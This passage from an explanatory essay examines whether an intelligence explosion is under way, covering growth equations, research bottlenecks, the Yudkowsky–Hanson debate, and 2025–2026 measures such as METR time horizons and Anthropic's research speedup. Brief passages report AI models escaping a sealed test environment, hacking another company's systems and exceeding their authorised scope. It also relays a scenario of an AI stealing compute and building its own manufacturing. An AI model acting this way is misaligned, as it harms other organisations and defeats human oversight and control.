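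Thorstad's remaining objections are that a single bottleneck is enough to slow growth, that computers will run into physical limits, and that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The physical limits are real but may be distant. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that once AI has taken over the research, software could become between a million and ten million billion times as efficient before reaching its limits. That would be 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace, which Forethought estimates at about a factor of ten a year. These figures are assumptions, but Thorstad doesn't show that the limits are closer.

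Some predictions of a singularity are more extraordinary than others. Thorstad disputes the prediction of sustained acceleration until machines are hundreds or thousands of times as intelligent as people, and he is right that the evidence for it is thin. A prediction of several years' progress in one year would need much less evidence, and on the figures above, such a burst doesn't even require λ to exceed β.

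### Experiments, chips and other bottlenecks

All of this assumes that AI can do all the work research requires. Thorstad bases his objection about bottlenecks partly on the work of Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. They showed in 2019 that if research also needs an essential input that AI can't supply, the scarcity of that input eventually limits how fast research progresses, however abundant everything else becomes.

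Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, nine for thinking and programming and one for an experiment on a fixed set of chips. If AI does the thinking and programming 100 times as fast, the project takes 1.09 weeks, so research is about nine times as fast. It can never be more than ten times as fast, because the experiment still takes a week. The research equation includes this limit if A starts at 1 and A/(0.9 + 0.1·A) replaces L. This expression rises with A but stays below 10. The table shows the results with β = 0.5 when the first doubling takes a year.

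| Case | Tenth doubling takes | 1,000-fold gain takes | Million-fold gain takes | Infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.6 | 0.54 years | 7.5 years | 11 years | 15 years |
| λ = 0.4 | 1.9 years | 14 years | 42 years | never |
| λ = 0.6, with the fixed experiment | 6.9 years | 26 years | about 750 years | never |

The bottleneck stops growth from accelerating once A has risen by only 80%, well before the tenfold ceiling. A project still takes six weeks at that point, and the experiment accounts for a sixth of that time, so thinking 1% faster speeds up the whole project by only 0.83%. Multiplying 0.83 by λ gives 0.5, which no longer exceeds β.

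People can be the bottleneck too, if there are tasks that AI can't yet do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency gains let the same chips run more AI researchers, and capability gains let AI take over more of the tasks. If AI does a share α of the tasks, research effort can never exceed

H·(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

where H is the number of human researchers and σ, which is below 1, measures how easily more of one task can replace another. With 90% of tasks automated and no substitution (σ = 0), the limit is 10 times what people could do alone, as in the example of the experiment. With σ = 0.5 it is 100 times, and if AI also takes over nine-tenths of the remaining tasks, it becomes 10,000 times. So the ceiling recedes as AI becomes more capable. But capability gains aren't enough by themselves, because without efficiency gains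 total effort can't exceed that of the people and AI researchers already available. A runaway needs both kinds of progress to continue.

A milder bottleneck sets no ceiling but can still keep the loop below the threshold. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* considers a case in which computing power for experiments has about two-thirds of the influence on research output and researchers have the rest. With a fixed number of chips, eight times as many researchers then count as only twice the effort. This cuts the returns to adding AI researchers to about a third of what they would otherwise be, which is below 1 on the article's estimates. The article calls on AI companies to test the assumption directly, for example by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of computing power.

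AI research could get around a shortage of chips in several ways. More efficient software lets many experiments run on fewer chips, and a good researcher may need fewer experiments. AI could also earn the money to buy more chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) includes this economic loop alongside the loop inside AI research. The economic loop is slower because people have to build factories and power stations, but it can relieve a bottleneck that better software can't.

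Cunningham and colleagues' method for measuring a loop is useful for coevolving systems in general. It measures each link by the percentage its output rises when its input rises by 1%. Multiplying these percentages along a loop gives the loop's strength, and adding up the strengths of all the loops that lead from A back to its own growth gives the feedback exponent. Suppose software that is 1% more efficient makes AI 0.8% more capable, and AI that is 1% more capable produces 0.7% more research. The loop's strength is then 0.56. If β is 0.5, past discoveries contribute another 0.5, and the total of 1.06 is just enough for growth to accelerate. If the second link weakens from 0.7 to 0.6, the total falls to 0.98 and growth slows down, even though software still affects capability as much as before. Their rough calibration puts the real loop below the threshold for acceleration in 2026, but getting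 stronger.

### One system pulling ahead, or many improving together

AI research as a whole could accelerate without a single system leaving everyone else behind. Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about this in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought one AI could improve itself faster than the world around it could react. Hanson expected improvement to come from many parties that copy, trade and compete with one another.

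Yudkowsky illustrates the role of timing with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led, on average, to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because 0.6% of the neutrons came from later decays and arrived with a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had reached 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. A tiny excess over 1 can thus be manageable or catastrophic, depending on how long each round takes. (Yudkowsky stresses that uranium isn't intelligent and that he isn't arguing by analogy.)

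In his scenario, each round of self-improvement is short because the AI rewrites its own software, or buys or steals time on other people's computers, without waiting for anybody to build a chip factory. By the time these quick improvements run out, the AI is clever enough to design proteins, which it orders from laboratories by email and uses to build its own manufacturing equipment.

Yudkowsky's main evidence is human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so gains in intelligence apparently didn't become drastically harder. People have also never been able to use their discoveries to give themselves larger or faster brains, as an AI could. Yudkowsky admits that this version of the evolutionary argument is much simplified. In addition, how brains respond to natural selection may be a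 poor guide to how AI software responds to research. The last part of the scenario is weaker still, because designing new molecular machines normally takes many rounds of physical experiment, and these experiments are a bottleneck of the kind just described.

Hanson argued that most progress comes from many small improvements, made by people who build on one another's work. In his view, powerful new architectures are rare, and a system's abilities depend mainly on accumulated knowledge, much of it acquired from others. When farming and industry sped up economic growth, the change spread, and no single village or factory took over the world. Hanson still expected growth to accelerate greatly. According to Yudkowsky, he forecast that a world economy with AI would double in between a month and a year, compared with roughly two decades now. Yudkowsky also says that Hanson hasn't confirmed his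 summary of Hanson's view.

Suppose everyone else copies each of the leader's improvements six months later. If the leader doubles its ability every year, it is never more than 1.4 times as capable as the rest, but if it doubles every month, it is 64 times as capable. With the same copying delay, then, either man could be right, depending on the doubling time. The growth law also matters. As with self-copying molecules, a lead protects a less efficient competitor only if the feedback exponent is well above 1.

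Projects' reliance on trade strengthens Hanson's case. A project that makes 5% of the discoveries in its field and then cuts itself off must become 20 times as productive to maintain its former pace. It also still needs chips and electricity from suppliers who may not have become any faster. But a project can keep reading what others publish while hiding its own results, so Hanson's case depends partly on how well projects can keep their results secret.

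In 2017, the program AlphaGo Zero became better at Go than any person by using only the rules and games against itself. Yudkowsky took this as support for his view, because a simple architecture had made centuries of accumulated human knowledge unnecessary. Hanson replied that one success in a board game is little evidence about systems that have to do many different things. Language models have since become a better example for his side, because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and much of their ability comes from the knowledge people accumulated.

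Competition can also remove obstacles to a runaway. Chalmers believes that if there is no intelligence explosion, the most likely reason is that people or the machines don't want one. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the American government wouldn't try to prevent AI, because another country would then develop it first. Vinge feared a very fast transition during an arms race, with both sides convinced that whoever succeeded first would win permanently. Competition among many parties, which keeps any one system from pulling ahead, may therefore make them all advance faster than any of them would choose.

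### Intelligence that depends on its surroundings

The systems theorist Francis Heylighen and the AI researcher François Chollet raise a more basic objection, that intelligence isn't located entirely inside a machine. Heylighen made this argument in "A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out", part of a symposium that Chalmers answered in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012). In Heylighen's view, a mind learns by acting on the world and seeing what happens, so a computer that only rewrites its own program has nothing to learn from. He expected superhuman intelligence to develop instead in the worldwide network of people and machines, which he called the global brain.

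Chollet's 2017 essay "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion" makes a similar case. A person with an exceptional brain who grew up without language, books or tools would achieve very little, and many people with very high IQs achieve nothing remarkable today. Chollet wrote that most of what we call human intelligence is stored in civilisation, and that a better brain in the same surroundings soon runs into their limits. Civilisation does improve itself, but he thought scientific progress had been roughly linear even though the number of scientists had grown exponentially.

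Suppose the ability of AI, x, grows according to dx/dt = k·x·y, where y is the support it gets from its surroundings, such as data, instruments, chips and skilled users. Heylighen and Chollet are right that there is no runaway if y never changes. But AI may improve its surroundings too, and if y rises in proportion to x, growth is hyperbolic. The runaway then takes place in the whole system of people, machines and institutions instead of in one machine. World population grew in roughly this way for a long time, although no individual brain was improving.

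Chollet's claim that progress is linear would also rule out this wider runaway, but the claim depends on how progress is measured. Chips improved exponentially, and output per worker in rich countries also grew exponentially.

The surroundings matter mainly through how fast they change, and different kinds of slowness have different effects. If y closes a fixed fraction of its gap with x each year, the finite-time singularity comes later but still happens. If y can rise only by a fixed amount each year, as when the same number of new chip factories opens annually, the growth *rate* of x also rises by a fixed amount each year. A rate that starts at 10% and gains one percentage point a year reaches 30% after twenty years. x then grows faster than any exponential but is finite on every date. If some step always takes a minimum time, such as the five years needed to test whether a drug prevents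 a disease for that long, no amount of intelligence produces a finite-time singularity, because Ord's argument about delays applies.

The minimum time needed to check a result differs enormously between fields. A program that writes software or proves theorems can often check its work within seconds and interacts mostly with other computers, while a program that studies ageing has to wait for organisms to age. Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish "narrow" capabilities, such as making AI software more efficient, from "broad" ones useful in the rest of the economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate for years while medicine, construction and government changed at roughly their usual pace.

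## AI progress and its surroundings in 2025 and 2026

In 2026 several heads of AI companies said that the singularity had begun or was close. In May, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that people would look back and realise they had been "standing in the foothills of the singularity", as quoted by the consultancy Global Advisors. Elon Musk wrote on 22 July that "We are in the Singularity". In a podcast released three days later, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said "We're now, like, in the singularity", as ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) reports. A few days before the podcast came out, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had left a sealed test environment and broken into another company's systems.

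### Which singularity they meant

None of the three defined the word, so its meaning has to be inferred from context. ABC News takes Altman to mean technology that improves itself, which is Good's intelligence explosion. Altman had been more cautious in a June 2025 essay, quoted in Shivam's *AI singularity explained* (2026). He described only a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", an early form of the process in which AI designs its own successors. Musk pointed to AI systems that had solved open mathematical problems and broken into computers, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*. He seems to argue that AI keeps surpassing what people thought possible, which is closest to Vinge's failure of prediction. Hassabis described a turning point that people will recognise afterwards, which fits von Neumann's historical sense.

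The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that nobody had said what they meant by the singularity. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he considers several meanings and argues that none fits. People can still switch AI off, they have not merged with it, and they can still see some way into the future. Good's machine would outdo everyone at every intellectual task, but by Marcus's count current systems pass at most two of the ten tests he once listed for AI at the level of the best humans. He also notes that companies which boasted of replacing staff with AI are quietly hiring again. This is some evidence of how useful AI is to employers, but little evidence of whether it speeds up AI research.

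In the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter combine Good's and Vinge's senses of the singularity, requiring a system that repeatedly improves itself and exceeds human intelligence. They argue that today's language models do neither. A model's internal settings stay fixed once training ends, so it learns nothing from its work, and people have to start another training run to get a better one.

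This rules out a machine that becomes more intelligent while it runs, but Good's machine designs a different machine. The bacteria in Lenski's flasks couldn't improve their own genes by effort either, yet their descendants became fitter. The fact that people still start each round matters more, but it concerns who controls the process rather than how fast it goes. Riemer and Peter also deny, probably correctly, that human and machine intelligence lie on a single scale, but a runaway in AI research requires only the ability to do AI research.

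The economist John Quiggin uses "singularity" in Kurzweil's sense, a nearly instantaneous change in what it means to be human. *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026), published in October, mostly reprints his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book. The review observed that computing and communication were advancing extremely fast while progress in much else had become very slow. His new copy of the book took six weeks to arrive from America, as it would have in his great-grandfather's time. The example is old and isn't evidence about the AI of 2026, but it illustrates how narrow capabilities can advance much faster than broad ones.

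Other researchers disputed the timing. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubted that even Altman believed the threshold had been reached, since Altman expected AI to do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. According to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, Bostrom sees the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement but says that current AI can't keep learning. He likens working with it to having a brilliant recruit who is always on the first day of the job. He also compared the singularity to the edge of a black hole, which someone falling in could cross without noticing. If he is right, how the present feels is poor evidence for either side, and measurements of the pace of progress matter more.

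### Test scores and the length of tasks

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single Capabilities Index. In its *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score rises about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. A later update, with data to September 2026, gives about 14 points a year since September 2024. The curve therefore bends once and is then nearly straight. On this scale there was an acceleration, but it didn't continue, as a runaway would require. (As with Elo ratings in chess, steady progress on one scale may be exponential on another.)

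METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, instead measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that it completes 50% of the time. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* (2025) explains that a task's length is the time human experts need to do it, and that METR uses a large number of tasks, mostly in software. The horizon rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to roughly twelve hours in early 2026, according to Shivam. That is a 180-fold increase, or one doubling about every three months. METR had earlier estimated one every seven months, and the UK's AI Security Institute later found a doubling time of 4.2 months for the length of task that models complete 80% of the time.

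By May 2026 METR's tasks were too short to measure the best models reliably. METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos at 16 hours or more, and warned that it can't reliably measure longer horizons with its present tasks. Beyond the longest tasks, the estimate depends on how quickly the success rate is assumed to fall, so the same results can give very different horizons. Suppose a model completes 60% of eight-hour tasks, the longest available. If its success rate falls by 10 percentage points each time task length doubles, it reaches 50% at 16 hours. If the rate falls by only 5 points, it reaches 50% at 32 hours.

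Success rates seem to fall slowly as tasks get longer. If a model had the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, its 80% horizon would be about a third as long as its 50% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon was only about a tenth as long, at 27 minutes compared with 4 hours 49 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* (2025). A model with finite ability could even have an infinite 50% horizon if it completed more than half of all tasks, however long they were.

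Longer tasks would help, but people have to do them first so that they can be timed. If the horizon starts at 16 hours and doubles every four months, it will reach four working months in a little under two years. Timing a person on a single task of that length would then take four months, as long as the horizon takes to double.

For a time, Anthropic's release dates looked even more like a singularity. Shivam reports that 444 days passed between Claude 3 Opus and Claude Opus 4, then 186 days until the next leading model, and then 73. Each gap was about 40% as long as the one before. If that had continued, Anthropic would have released infinitely many models by the end of March 2026. Instead, the gaps in 2026 have averaged about 60 days. Companies also choose when to release a model and what to call it, so shorter gaps don't necessarily mean faster progress.

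Different explanations of the faster growth in time horizons lead to different forecasts. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, attributes it to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Companies could increase this training very quickly while it used little of their computing power. Once it uses a large share, it can grow only as fast as their total computing power, so the post predicts slower progress in 2026 or 2027.

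Forecasts of a slowdown have a poor record too. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), a Wharton team fitted several curves to METR's data early in 2026 and predicted a levelling-off, but the next model far exceeded their forecast. The essay accepts that all such growth ends eventually, but not necessarily when somebody analyses it.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

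In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's research in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Claude made the ratings itself, which is a reason for caution. Despite this increase, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of progress due to AI.

The two findings are consistent. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. AI would have to do half the work to double the pace this way. It can also help people with the work they still lead, which the 26% doesn't include.

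AI does best on research tasks with a clear score. Shivam describes a test in which Claude Mythos Preview made training code about 52 times as fast, while a skilled person made it about four times as fast. In an experiment on AI safety, Claude agents closed 97% of the gap between a starting score and the best attainable one, while two researchers closed 23% in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Anthropic said its models still lag in choosing goals.

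#### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside estimate came on 5 November, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff had spent eleven weeks examining internal data, including the scores of unreleased models, and had interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the range of results:

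| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (perhaps 1.3 to 3) |
| Anthropic's version of Epoch's index | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index with other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If that is right and the pace has doubled, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one, so AI makes research about 1.7 times as fast. That would be consistent with Anthropic's public statement in August that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just under two and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

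Earlier in 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd warned in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos was a single data point and might reflect an unusually large increase in computing power. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration it found, but it thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025.

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's index may exaggerate progress on messier work because it covers well-specified tasks that a computer can mark. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. The result for all developers is lower, and METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than other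 companies'.

Unreleased models also matter. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that anyone who looked only at public models could see a constant pace apart from one jump at Mythos. Including newer internal models raised Anthropic's published estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

Anthropic's employees reported much larger gains. In informal polls, those using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR considered this very weak evidence. Even if the answers were accurate, the company's progress could have only doubled. In the research equation, progress rises with research effort to the power λ, so a 12-fold increase in effort doubles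 progress if λ is about 0.28. The Decoder notes that a proper test would compare the same researchers with and without AI, and nobody has run one.

The public can't check METR's most important evidence because Anthropic removed most of it from the report. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained that revealing what causes the speedup could help others go faster. Such secrecy probably slows the field overall but may help the leader pull ahead, which matters for the old disagreement between Hanson and Yudkowsky.

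#### Why a doubled pace need not be a runaway

Sceptics and believers mostly disagree about whether AI gets better at finding ideas faster than ideas get harder to find. The technologist Ramez Naam argued in September that there is no intelligence explosion yet. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), by the economics blogger Noah Smith, summarises Naam's reasons: AI can automate only short pieces of research, each gain in ability adds less speed than the one before, and further acceleration would need exponentially more computing power and money. Naam also saw no acceleration in the public data. METR's report, two months later, disputes only this last point. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas likewise found that AI progress had accelerated but that each unit of it cost more than the one before.

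The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, by contrast, thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where AI improved suddenly because it could practise on problems whose answers a computer can check. An automated researcher that worked ten times as fast as a person, day and night, would do roughly 50 times as much in a week. But a large training run may take weeks, so the automated researchers Patel imagines could spend much of their time waiting.

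Naam's post and METR's report, two months apart, don't settle the question, because even a loop too weak for a runaway can double the pace of progress. Suppose p is the combined strength of the loops, which Cunningham and colleagues estimated in September to be below the runaway threshold of 1. If outside inputs such as chips grow at a steady rate, progress eventually settles at a growth rate proportional to 1/(1 − p). This rate doubles if p rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and doubles again if p rises to 0.875, which is still below 1. METR's doubling is therefore compatible with Cunningham's estimate. The equation also implies that below the threshold, progress would slow if the outside inputs stopped growing.

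### Investment, chips and electricity

So far the outside inputs have grown quickly, because investors respond to better AI by paying for more computers. According to Tom's Hardware, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than in 2025. At that rate, spending doubles in about 15 months. Investment is the largest response that strengthens the loop, though it grows more slowly than task horizons.

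Computing capacity has lagged behind demand. According to the French site Clubic, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that the company had planned its capacity for tenfold annual growth, but that revenue and usage had grown at an annual rate of about eightyfold in the first quarter. Over three months, usage would multiply by 1.8 at the planned rate and by 3 at the actual rate, so Anthropic would have needed about two-thirds more computing power by the end of the quarter than it had planned.

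Electricity supply is harder to increase. In September, Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the largest operational AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Power stations and chip factories take years to build. Even so, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in computing power, data or algorithms that would prevent further progress within 12 months, though METR isn't confident of this and changed its view several times during the assessment.

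Investors will keep paying only if they expect customers to pay. In *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026), Quiggin argues that the elasticity of demand is decisive. This is the percentage by which purchases of computation rise when its price falls by 1%. If the price halves ten times, an elasticity of 1.2 means that total spending quadruples, so revenue from each improvement helps fund the next, while an elasticity of 0.8 means that spending falls to a quarter. At exactly 1, spending stays the same, and Quiggin says computing has been close to this point for decades.

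He thinks AI could take over the economy if demand grows fast enough. Otherwise, he expects it to transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and most of the money invested in data centres to be lost. In late November he found the second outcome slightly more plausible. The response from customers can therefore strengthen or weaken the loop, depending on how fast demand grows, which nobody knows precisely.

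### Slow adoption by firms

Most firms have adopted AI much more slowly than AI has improved. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of large companies were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of companies reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37%. Higher output at one stage of work also doesn't always lead to higher output at the next. A study that MIT Sloan describes found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

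Some AI company staff expect explosive economic growth. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) cites Amodei's suggestion of 10 to 15% a year and another researcher's advice to expect economic doublings in the 2030s. Moll and Imas agree that an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, but consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years. They think 4 to 5% is more reasonable and expect AI to affect output after long and variable delays.

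| What grows | Doubling time at the rate given |
|---|---|
| Task horizons of leading models | 3 to 4 months |
| Capital spending of the four companies | 15 months |
| Share of American firms using AI | 28 months |
| An economy growing by 4 to 5% a year | 14 to 18 years |

These doublings differ greatly in speed, though they aren't equally important and the share of firms can't exceed 100%. Slow adoption limits the loop that runs through the wider economy by reducing revenue. It has little immediate effect on the loop inside an AI company, which can use a new model before anyone else.

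Smith suggests that adoption may come in many bursts. Electrification, for example, raised productivity quickly in an industry once it became worth using there, and the gains then tailed off. He calls these bursts "little local Singularities". In the terms used here, each would be an S-shaped curve. Even a steady rise in AI ability could produce many of them as it passed one threshold after another.

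### Tests and laws that arrive late

Researchers have had to replace AI tests almost as fast as they could write them. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematical problems, was about 5% when the set appeared in July 2025, but Epoch AI declared a corrected version saturated in September 2026. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped relying on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming test, after finding faulty marking in many of the problems it examined. New tests help outsiders follow progress, but they also give companies new training targets, so they can strengthen the loop as well as measure it.

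Governments have taken years to respond to AI progress. In July 2026 the European Union postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, some of which had been due to take effect that August. The first will now apply from December 2027, 16 months later than planned. If task horizons keep doubling every four months, AI systems will then handle tasks 16 times as long as in August 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which regulates the developers of the most advanced models, takes effect in January 2027.

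The American federal government has mostly asked for voluntary cooperation. In June President Trump signed an order asking companies to let the government evaluate their products before wider release, ABC News reports. On 29 September he and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it isn't legally enforceable. None of these measures had noticeably slowed AI research by the time of METR's report, although companies may change their plans before a law takes effect.

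### Pauses and the growth equation

AI companies reacted fastest. After the July break-in, OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic, which had found similar incidents in its own tests, paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. Another incident on 20 September led OpenAI to announce within five days that it was pausing training of its most capable models. Reuters reported that the company also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

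These pauses show that the surroundings can respond within a single doubling of task horizons. Their effect depends on which part of the growth equation dx/dt = k·x^p they change. A two-week pause sets k to zero for that time and postpones any finite-time singularity by two weeks. A permanent slowdown to half speed halves k and doubles the time remaining. In Smith's example, halving the pace would move an intelligence explosion from 2032 to about 2037. Five years is more than enough time for a law to pass or a power station to open, though Smith thinks the delay would gain little.

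A response that strengthens as AI improves could lower the exponent p itself. Suppose companies had to test each model before using it to build the next, and the tests took twice as long each time ability doubled. Ability would then rise only linearly, no matter how quickly AI did the research between tests.

Companies have a reason not to wait, since a competitor may go ahead. In July more than 1,100 researchers at leading AI companies asked governments to prepare ways to slow development if automated research started to outpace institutions. One of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", according to Shivam. In September Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's SpaceXAI supported him, while Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, disagreed.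 METR found the faster pace at Anthropic in the same months.

Outside evaluation doesn't yet delay the next model. In May METR judged that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the August report. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The review appeared on 5 November, 16 weeks after that date, and by then Anthropic had finished training at least two more models.
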